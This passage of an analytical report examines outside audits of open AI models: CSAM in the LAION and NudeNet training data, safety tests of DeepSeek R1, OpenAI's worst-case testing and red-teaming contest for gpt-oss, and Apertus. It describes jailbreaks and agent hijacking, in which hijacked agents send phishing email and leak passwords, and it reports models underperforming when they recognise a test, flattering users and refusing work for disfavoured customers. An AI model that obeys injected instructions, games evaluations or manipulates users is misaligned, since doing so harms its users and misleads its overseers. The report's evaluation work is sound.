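The trained models were harder to deal with than the dataset, because withdrawing a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. Thiel thought most of the harm came from the models. He was most worried about Stable Diffusion 1.5, and guessed that hobbyists had made thousands of other models from it, mostly to produce better explicit images. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used these models to make sexual images of schoolchildren. He recommended in his report that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards, but at the end of December 2023 he knew of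 none that had been withdrawn. By the time Re-LAION-5B appeared, the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Global Village Space. That made the original harder to find, but people could still use the copies and derived models they already had.

The first four of the five steps from access to adoption eventually succeeded for the dataset, but adoption depended on volunteers. There was almost no fix for models already trained on the original, because a corrected dataset helps only someone who trains a new model on it. Thiel thought newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved, though their developers also disclosed less about the training data.

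### What the search required

The Observatory already used PhotoDNA to screen the social media posts it collected for other research, and Thiel had worked on security and child safety at Facebook. The study still needed help from Microsoft, Thorn, NCMEC and the Canadian Centre. Few of the people who could download LAION-5B had access to any such tools, experience or help.

Researchers used NudeNet, a much smaller public dataset, for years before an outside check found abuse images in it. The dataset has more than 700,000 images and is used to build software that detects nudity. It had been available for download since June 2019 when, some six years later, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked it. The Centre reports in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive images of minors. More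 than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

Mark Russo, an app developer, had found the problem by accident. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended his accounts after he uploaded the data to his Google Drive without knowing what was in it. Russo reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he could not get back into his accounts for months. His experience gives others a reason not to examine such data.

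Britain has begun to reduce the legal risk for people who test whether AI models can produce abuse images. In November 2025 the government proposed a "technology testing defence" for them, which Hanson (2025) set out in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Until then, according to DIGIT, criminal liability had prevented developers from running such tests. The bill became law in April 2026. The defence described in the letter is for testing models, which is a different task from searching a training dataset for existing images.

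Funding was also a problem. Thiel's study began with a tip rather than a commission, and the Observatory depended on founding grants that were about to run out. In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the eight-person team was breaking up. Conservative groups had sued the Observatory or its researchers three times over its work on election and vaccine rumours, a congressional committee had subpoenaed its documents, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars on lawyers. Stanford denied that it was closing the group under outside pressure. It said the Observatory faced "funding challenges" and would continue its child-safety work under a new leader.

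DiResta, the Observatory's former research director and a defendant in one of the suits, disagrees. *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) says Stanford shut the group down because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. A federal court dismissed the suit against DiResta on 1 July 2026, two years after the team had broken up. DiResta lost a job in the affair and is not a neutral witness, but even by Stanford's account the group was short of money within months of its best-known audit. None of the suits DiResta and Platformer describe concerned child safety. They put the Observatory's audits of training data at risk only because the same small group also did the work the suits challenged.

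### Could anyone have checked a closed dataset?

Thiel says his study was possible only because LAION had been open about its data, and he suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. He had expected critics to blame open models for what he found, and he wanted closed developers to let outsiders audit their data too.

Closed developers can search their own data, though, as Amazon has done. In 2025 it reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images found in material gathered for training, according to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon says it removed the images before training its models. In that respect it did better than LAION, whose data had been used to train image generators for more than a year before the Stanford study.

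Outsiders learned much less from Amazon's search. The company did not tell NCMEC where the images came from, so NCMEC could neither trace the material nor get it taken down, and it called the reports "inactionable". Amazon also said it had set its scanner to be over-inclusive, which produced many false positives, so outsiders cannot tell how many real abuse images it found. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025, and for six months journalists and politicians mistook these for reports of AI-generated images. All of them came from scans of training data.

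Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and have reported suspected images. NCMEC says that companies other than Amazon sent few AI-related reports but gave enough detail to act on, so keeping its data secret did not force Amazon to give so little detail. A Thorn data scientist told Bloomberg that many more companies had asked for help with cleaning datasets over the past year. The LAION affair may have encouraged them, though nobody has shown this. With closed data, the public still has to trust each company's account of what it searched for and what it found.

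Publishing only a model's weights would not let outsiders do this kind of search. Thiel needed the list of images, and no known way of inspecting Stable Diffusion's weights would have produced one. Outsiders could run the same kind of search on the training data of a fully open language model.

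## DeepSeek: outside tests of released models and what followed

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It roughly matched o1, a leading OpenAI reasoning model, in mathematics, and DeepSeek reported a far lower training cost than its rivals were thought to have paid. DeepSeek let anyone download and change the weights but did not publish the training data. Outsiders could not search that data as Thiel had searched LAION-5B, so most studied how the model responds to prompts. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model on the site, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

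People use the name R1 for both the full model, which has 671 billion weights, and several smaller models that DeepSeek made by training existing ones on the full model's answers. DeepSeek also runs an app and a paid service. A flaw in one of these may be absent from the others.

### The first tests

Security companies were among the first to examine DeepSeek. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* lists early work by Wiz, NowSecure and Cisco. Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet and told the company, which quickly secured it. This was an ordinary security fix because the database sat on DeepSeek's own servers.

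Academic researchers concentrated on the model. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. R1's unsafe answers were also more detailed and easier to recognise as unsafe. Of the older OpenAI models tested in an earlier study, only GPT-3.5 seemed to do worse than R1, though nobody had checked the earlier study's results by hand.

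*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise reports harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. In its experiments, R1 also wrote jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on small open models from Google and Meta. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports milder findings. It found that DeepSeek's language models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that they behaved differently in Chinese and English. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) took its test categories from the Chinese government's safety standard for AI services. Its evaluators warn that their choice of questions and scoring rules will have biased the results somewhat.

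These groups used different questions, which may be why they disagree about direct requests. Relying on any single percentage would be unwise. The results are more consistent when DeepSeek's own models are compared. Both *Thoughtology* and *Safety Boundaries* found R1 riskier than V3, an earlier DeepSeek model built on the same base, so the training that taught R1 to reason may have weakened its refusals.

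### Peer review in *Nature*

DeepSeek first described R1 in a preprint, which no journal had reviewed. It then submitted the work to *Nature*, which published it on 17 September 2025. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review.

Scientific American reports that the referees' comments led DeepSeek to explain more about the model's safety and the kinds of data it had trained on, and to describe R1 in less human terms. In exchanges with the referees, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the base model had learned from the web, which contains a lot of AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said that unless developers share most of this process publicly, it is very hard to evaluate whether their systems pose risks.

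The published paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges in a safety statement that jailbreaks can extract dangerous instructions from R1, that better reasoning makes such instructions more workable, and that further fine-tuning could remove the model's protections. It rates R1's built-in safety as "moderate", about the same as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

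The details are in a safety report, which DeepSeek also added to its revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks agreed with human ones on more than 95% of a sample. R1 on its own answered unsafely 25.2% of the time, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4o, 17.6% for V3 and 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the filters from DeepSeek's official service, R1's rate fell to 8.5%.

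Those filters are separate from R1 and do not come with its weights. The service first checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of safety rules, and V3's assessment determines whether the service withdraws the answer. By DeepSeek's own figures, someone who runs a downloaded copy of R1 without adding filters gets unsafe answers to such questions about three times as often as someone using the official service.

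An auditor who tests DeepSeek only through its app cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, and DeepSeek can change the filter overnight. With downloaded weights, the auditor can test the model alone, then add a filter and measure the difference.

DeepSeek's commentary is more favourable than its figures. It says R1 did "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. That is defensible with the filters on, when 6.6% of those answers were unsafe. Without them the figure was 28.9%, worse than R1's overall unfiltered rate of 25.2%. The comparison with other companies is also uneven, because their results include whatever filters those companies apply. Claude's 10.7% should therefore be compared with R1's filtered rate of 8.5%, and by that measure DeepSeek's service did slightly better.

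The report uses public leaderboard scores recorded in April 2025, so DeepSeek did at least some of this work three months after releasing the model. Peer review gave outsiders much information they had lacked, and some of it was credible because it was unflattering to DeepSeek. But the referees were assessing tests that DeepSeek had designed and run. One referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand", but he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside its models. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* is harsher, calling the safety evaluation limited and the account of the training data opaque.

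### The American government's evaluation

Two weeks after the *Nature* paper, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, so American taxpayers funded the work.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

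One set of CAISI's tests covered agent hijacking. An AI agent doing a task for its user, such as sorting email, has to read material written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material for the agent to follow. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

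A ratio like this can be large even when both rates are low. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that attackers hijacked V3.1 in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none. If these figures are right, the problem was serious in absolute terms too.

CAISI also sent the models plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. This agrees with the finding in *Safety Boundaries* that attacks easily overcame DeepSeek's refusals. The 94% figure applies to requests that used the jailbreak, not to harmful requests from ordinary users.

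The comparison was probably also uneven, in the opposite direction to DeepSeek's own report. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, describes its later practice. For safety tests, CAISI used American models through their developers' services with the filters switched on, and ran Chinese weights on its own servers with no filters added. This is a sensible way to find out what a business faces if it runs its own copy, but it is weaker evidence of whether American training makes the model itself safer. The only American open-weight model in the 2025 comparison was gpt-oss, so it offers the nearest like-for-like test, but NIST's headline figures combine the American models.

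NIST's announcement was openly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, who makes AI models without safety training and so also has an interest, calls the evaluation a hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford rightly complains that outsiders cannot repeat tests that use private benchmarks, and that CAISI counted how often models echoed misleading Chinese government narratives without a similar test for American narratives. Hartford is also right that a model running on your own computer doesn't send your data to China, but the hijacking and jailbreaking results concern the weights, so they apply to a model run locally too. Hartford is wrong to say that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model, because the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open.

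CAISI called the results preliminary and acknowledged limits to its methods, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, but Lutnick's statement included neither caveat.

### Political words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment testing whether R1 writes worse code when the customer is someone the Chinese Communist Party dislikes.

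The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks. Before each task, they told the model in one sentence that it was an assistant that generates code, and usually added whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The customer had no bearing on the task. They tried 121 wordings with every task and ran each combination five times, which came to

121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250

prompts for each model they tested. A second AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the AI grader proved 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

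When the prompt mentioned no customer, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. This was unremarkable, since a Western open model scored 16%, according to Uren (2025) in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8 percentage points.

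How strong is that evidence? Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, it is 47 or 48. The standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it) is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375,

and the gap of 0.082 is about 2.2 times as large. Chance would produce a gap that wide, in one direction or the other, about three times in a hundred. With 120 other wordings to compare with the baseline, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising even if politics made no difference. This is a rough calculation, because it treats five attempts at the same task as independent.

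The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence. CrowdStrike's better argument is that mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet all significantly raised the rate, which is less likely to happen by chance. But CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate for every wording or say whether it corrected for making so many comparisons. It also doesn't give rates for Western models, which might also write worse code for some customers. In figures that CrowdStrike released earlier, code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Many models might write worse code for the Islamic State, for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics.

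CrowdStrike's finding about refusals is more convincing. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always complied. R1 often wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

The reason the code gets worse is unknown. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given certain names bad associations, which then affected unrelated work, but it did not test this idea. Some news coverage made the effect sound deliberate. VentureBeat, for example, used a headline saying that DeepSeek "injects" the bugs.

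Because the weights are public, others could try to repeat the result. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes an attempt by participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They ran 20 tasks five times each with two of the political triggers and a neutral control, and saw no noticeable difference. They then tried 282 samples from a public security benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of an AI grader, and again saw none.

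This failure doesn't settle much. With 100 answers per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27% would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten. The bigger puzzle is why 85% of the MATS team's code was vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to make it worse. A commenter who read some of the code agreed that it was insecure, so the grader was probably not at fault, and the tasks may have invited mistakes. gersonkroiz also points out that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and that the MATS team had no security background. The effect of political words remains unconfirmed, and anyone choosing a coding assistant might worry more that the baseline share of insecure code was 19% in one test and 85% in the other.

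### Auditors with something to gain

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and CrowdStrike sells protection against the kind of flaw it reported. Neither worked for DeepSeek, so they avoided the problem of auditors depending on fees from the company they audit. But their own interests may have influenced what they looked for and how they presented their findings.

I expect that sort of bias to show up more in the choice of questions than in the numbers, and CAISI's later work supports this. In 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found the new model cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a set it had committed to in advance. An agency that only wanted to discredit DeepSeek would be unlikely to publish the cost result. The same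 evaluation also showed that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks favored its own model. V4 looked about two months behind the best American models on those benchmarks and about eight months behind on CAISI's.

Commercial and national rivalry also brought funding for tests that might not otherwise have happened. Findings deserve the most trust when people with different interests reach them separately. R1's weakness relative to V3 is the best example, because two outside groups found it and DeepSeek's own figures show it too. Several groups also found that jailbreaks work easily on DeepSeek's models. The twelvefold figure for hijacking comes from CAISI alone, and others would have to rebuild its simulated attacks to check it. CAISI's later joint work with British evaluators on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, at least involved a second government.

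### What DeepSeek and its users did

Neither NIST's announcement nor CrowdStrike's write-up mentions telling DeepSeek about the flaws before publication. DeepSeek had not officially responded when Tom's Hardware reported CrowdStrike's earlier figures. The clearest case of a report followed by a fix is the database that Wiz found, which was unrelated to the model weights. DeepSeek answered its critics at length for its *Nature* paper, perhaps because publication depended on it.

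DeepSeek's models have not become steadily more secure. CAISI found R1-0528 the most secure of the three it tested in 2025, although V3.1 was released later. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service and found that it still had a publicly known weakness of its predecessor, V3.2.

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro that spring covered ability and cost but not security. Its report on GLM-5.2 included V4 for comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist both hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, so a developer can evidently publish weights and still do better on security than DeepSeek had. The report can't be used to measure how much DeepSeek's security had improved since 2025, because this time CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks against each model. A fair comparison would use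 the same attacks on R1, V3.1 and V4, which is possible because the older weights are still available.

There is little sign that the findings deterred users. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and NIST's evaluation that autumn, while researchers were repeatedly publishing unfavourable test results. That count ends too early to capture any reaction to the CAISI or CrowdStrike findings, and it doesn't show whether a company that downloaded R1 used it, added filters or later replaced it. A free model that is good at mathematics and programming is attractive, and a business may reasonably accept weak refusals if only its own staff use the model. It has more reason to worry about hijacking, which harms the business itself.

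### Reporting flaws to everyone affected

Telling DeepSeek about a flaw in R1 would not be enough, because other companies host the model and sell access to it, and developers have built new models from it. The jailbreaks in *Thoughtology* also worked on models from Google and Meta, so those companies would want to know about them too.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting problems of this kind, modelled on software security. Researchers would follow agreed rules on how they test and report flaws on a standard form, which would make the flaws easier to submit, reproduce and rank by urgency. Such a form would have helped with CrowdStrike's study. The MATS team had to guess at details of the experiment, so they could not tell whether the effect was absent or they had failed to copy the test correctly.

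The second proposal is that developers run disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. This protection matters most for closed models, where the developer can also suspend a researcher's account. Someone testing downloaded weights doesn't need an account but may still face legal risk, as people searching for abuse images in training data did.

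They also call for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it affects. For open-weight models, this is probably the most useful of the three proposals and the hardest to implement. Nobody has a list of who is running R1. A report that goes to every hosting company and downstream developer will also be hard to keep secret, so the coordinator would have to decide how much detail to send and when.

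Hosting companies can add safeguards without DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* recommends that anyone offering the model as a service add a filter like the one on DeepSeek's own service, and it includes the instructions V3 follows when reviewing a conversation. A host that learned of a new jailbreak could add a rule to its filter the same day, without waiting for DeepSeek to train a safer model, but this would protect only against misuse of the host's own service.

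## gpt-oss and Apertus: outside checks invited before release

Outsiders could test DeepSeek's R1 only after its weights were public, when no finding could have stopped the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. That August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not withdraw in the same way. People have since downloaded that model more than 3 million times in a single month.

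Checking a model before publication largely avoids the problem of adoption. No flawed copies are in circulation yet, so everyone who downloads the model gets the corrected version. In the invented example used earlier, a user had a 9 in 100 chance of ending up with a corrected model, because only 0.3 of users switched to the fix. If the developer makes the same fix before release, that 0.3 becomes 1, and the chance is

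0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.30.

Fewer people can examine an unreleased model, so the 0.6 chance of finding the flaw is probably too high. But the early check would do worse than the late one only if that chance fell below 0.18. After an early check, the developer can also still delay or cancel the release.

The sum applies only to people who use the model as published. Others will train its safeguards away, so a check before release also has to cover what they could do with the modified model.

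### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models on 5 August 2025, the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

Other developers had estimated the dangers of their open models by reporting how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that a determined attacker won't use the released version unmodified. The team, all at OpenAI, therefore took the attacker's role. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model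 from scratch.

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Under this policy, a model has "High" biological capability if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Nobody can test that directly, so the team used substitute tasks, most of them harmless, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at correcting laboratory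 procedures, even after extra training aimed at that skill.

The hacking results were similar. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the modified model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level security puzzles. None of the models tested could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network, even with hints.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored about as well. The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss because Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same hostile training, which an attacker could presumably have used to improve them too.

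The standard of comparison changed during the work. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Then two more Chinese models appeared, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI cites their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. This reasoning is acceptable for a single release, but if every developer follows it, open models can become far more dangerous through a series of steps that each seem too small to block.

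Another of the team's results suggests that some checks should happen much earlier. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology material in the training data to try to limit what gpt-oss learned, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say other teams have had more success with filtering, so the method may matter. An auditor who discovers a few weeks before release that the filter failed can do little about it, because using a better filter would mean repeating the training run, which took 2.1 million processor-hours the first time.

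### What the reviewers saw and changed

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how it reviewed the worst-case method for OpenAI. SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed it. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the hostile training data, and a one-hour question session with the team. The review took place before OpenAI used the method on gpt-oss, but METR read transcripts of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had already put through similar training. SecureBio later tested the modified gpt-oss.

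OpenAI kept the review narrow, considering only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, helped to draw out or measure dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or advise on whether OpenAI should release the model.

Within those limits, the reviewers improved the experiment. For example, METR asked OpenAI to separate questions that a model refused from questions that it could not answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused them, and anyone who saw only the score might have concluded that it could not answer them.

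METR also examined ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can correct mistakes in published laboratory procedures. The earlier o3 model had beaten the expert standard on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's risk rating might depend heavily on this one test. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, corrected it and ran the models again. It also added training material closer to the test, and built a new test from scientists' own laboratory procedures that were not available online. Every model fell short of OpenAI's expert standard on the new test as well, so the favourable rating no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone.

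In all, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. It says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It gives reasons for declining the other three urgent ones:

- A reviewer wanted every test repeated with a stronger set-up, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
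- A reviewer wanted ProtocolQA dropped from the criteria, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test measured quite the same skill.
- A reviewer wanted an estimate of what an attacker could do with a closed model and an open one together, using the open one where the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless substitute questions, so the calculation would show little.

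The third reply is the least satisfying. It explains why OpenAI's existing tests could not answer the question, but an attacker would ask harmful questions, which closed models do refuse.

OpenAI's and METR's counts differ slightly. METR says it made 17 of the recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. That leaves 6 urgent recommendations to come from the other reviewers, who made only 5 in total. OpenAI also counts nine of METR's 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

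More importantly, METR and OpenAI also disagree about whether OpenAI followed METR's recommendation to set clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented. METR considers it only partly addressed, because OpenAI described its decision as holistic, weighing test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not reveal the thresholds or how it had set them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what result would have stopped the release, though they can still judge whether OpenAI measured the model well.

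METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve its account before publication. METR says the approval process did not alter its conclusions, but a comparison between the draft paper and the published one was cut from the passage about risk thresholds because OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential. METR disclosed both the agreement and the cut, so readers know what the missing material concerned.

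### A contest after the weights were out

On the day it published the weights, OpenAI opened a contest for finding new safety problems in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The prize fund was $500,000, fifty times the maximum total for its 2022 ChatGPT contest. Under the rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), each team had three weeks to submit up to five findings, with the prompts, the model's outputs and the means to reproduce them. The organisers were especially interested in deception, sabotage and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Judges scored each finding for severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method.

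In 2022 all the judges worked for OpenAI. This time three of the seven did, and the others included people from Anthropic, a rival developer, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The requirement for reproducible evidence was another improvement.

More than 5,900 people took part, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from MCML, a German machine-learning centre whose team did well. Durner, a participant, reports more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Each could contain up to five findings, so the judges may have had as many as 3,000 to assess in the 16 days the timetable allowed.

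OpenAI divided the money into ten prizes of $50,000, so about one entry in sixty won. The average return was about $800 per entry, which is not much for up to three weeks of skilled work. Some entrants had other reasons to take part. Holistic AI, one of the winners, used the announcement to promote its AI governance product. For everyone else, a contest of this kind pays well for a spectacular discovery and nothing for careful work that finds a modest problem or confirms that the model behaves as its developer says, even though a buyer deciding whether to install the model might value the careful work more.

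Durner presented ways around the model's refusals, leaks of documents the model had been given to consult, and signs that it underperformed when it recognised an evaluation. Durner's favourite entry was by another team, which found a different way past the refusals. The team used the model's internal activity to help explain why their method worked, which they could not have done through a chat window. They also showed that the method worked on o4-mini.

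OpenAI could act on that finding for o4-mini, which runs on its own servers, but not for the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people had already downloaded. It had promised to publish a report and a dataset of the confirmed findings, which would help developers test later models but also help anyone who wanted to attack gpt-oss-20b.

People who build products on gpt-oss can fix some problems themselves. OpenAI suggests that they train their copies to resist attacks they encounter, and warns that some will need extra safeguards to match those around its own services. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models it published later that may help. They are versions of gpt-oss trained to label content according to a policy the user supplies, so a hosting company could use one as a filter.

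OpenAI could have run much the same contest before release by letting entrants use gpt-oss-20b through a service it controlled. They would have had less access to the model's internals, but OpenAI could have acted on what they found before anyone downloaded the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list this kind of staged release among the methods that need more research.

The contest also excluded modified versions of the model, which had worried OpenAI most. Entrants could inspect the weights but not alter them or train the model further. OpenAI may not have wanted to pay hundreds of strangers to make more dangerous versions of its model, which would be understandable. But the restriction meant that the large public search covered only the published version, while OpenAI and a few invited experts dealt with modified ones in private.

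### Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a family of fully open models from a project led by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, which comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Unlike version 1.0, released in September 2025, it can interpret images and sound as well as text.

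Testers manually checked Apertus 1.5 on nine subjects before its release. These included help with weapons of mass destruction and hacking, which also concern OpenAI, as well as less catastrophic but probably more common harms, such as harmful health advice and defamation of private individuals. The testers also examined prompt injection through the new kinds of input, such as instructions hidden in a picture. Version 1.0 accepted only text, so its tests could not have covered these attacks.

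The Apertus project has published far more than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The release includes the weights, the code for training and data preparation, the evaluation software, copies of the models saved partway through training, and downloads of all the training datasets. Xu and colleagues also published the charter, which states how the models should behave and guided the last stages of training. An auditor can therefore check the models' behavior against a written standard, whereas METR could not obtain OpenAI's threshold even under a nondisclosure agreement.

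These materials would help with problems that auditors of other models couldn't solve. CrowdStrike, for example, could only guess why R1 might write worse code for some customers. Apertus 1.5 comes with a copy from each main stage of its later training, so an auditor who finds odd behaviour can run the same test on each copy and see when it first appears. The earliest copy is the base model, from before the stages in which developers normally teach a model to refuse. Auditors can use it to look for knowledge that the finished model might decline to reveal. Because the image data is public, outsiders could also search it as Thiel searched LAION-5B.

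The project can also reach some of its users after release. Anyone can download the finished models from Hugging Face after agreeing to an acceptable-use policy, and the project uses this step to send updates to those who deploy the models. If an auditor later finds a serious flaw, the project can warn these users, which DeepSeek could not do for R1. The warning will miss some users because the licence lets people pass on copies, and those planning to misuse the model are unlikely to read the updates. But an email about a known flaw could be quite useful to a hospital or town council that wants to run the model safely.

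Releasing all this material does not guarantee that anyone will study it. Apertus is less capable than the best open-weight models. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models still trail models released as weights alone, and are becoming rarer as development grows more expensive and complex. Apertus is an excellent subject for auditors who want to learn how training produces bad behaviour, but those who want to protect the most people may have to work on more popular models about which they know much less.

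As with Stable Diffusion, correcting the training data would not fix a model already trained on it. The developers made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, so 1.5 started with whatever 1.0 had learned from its data.

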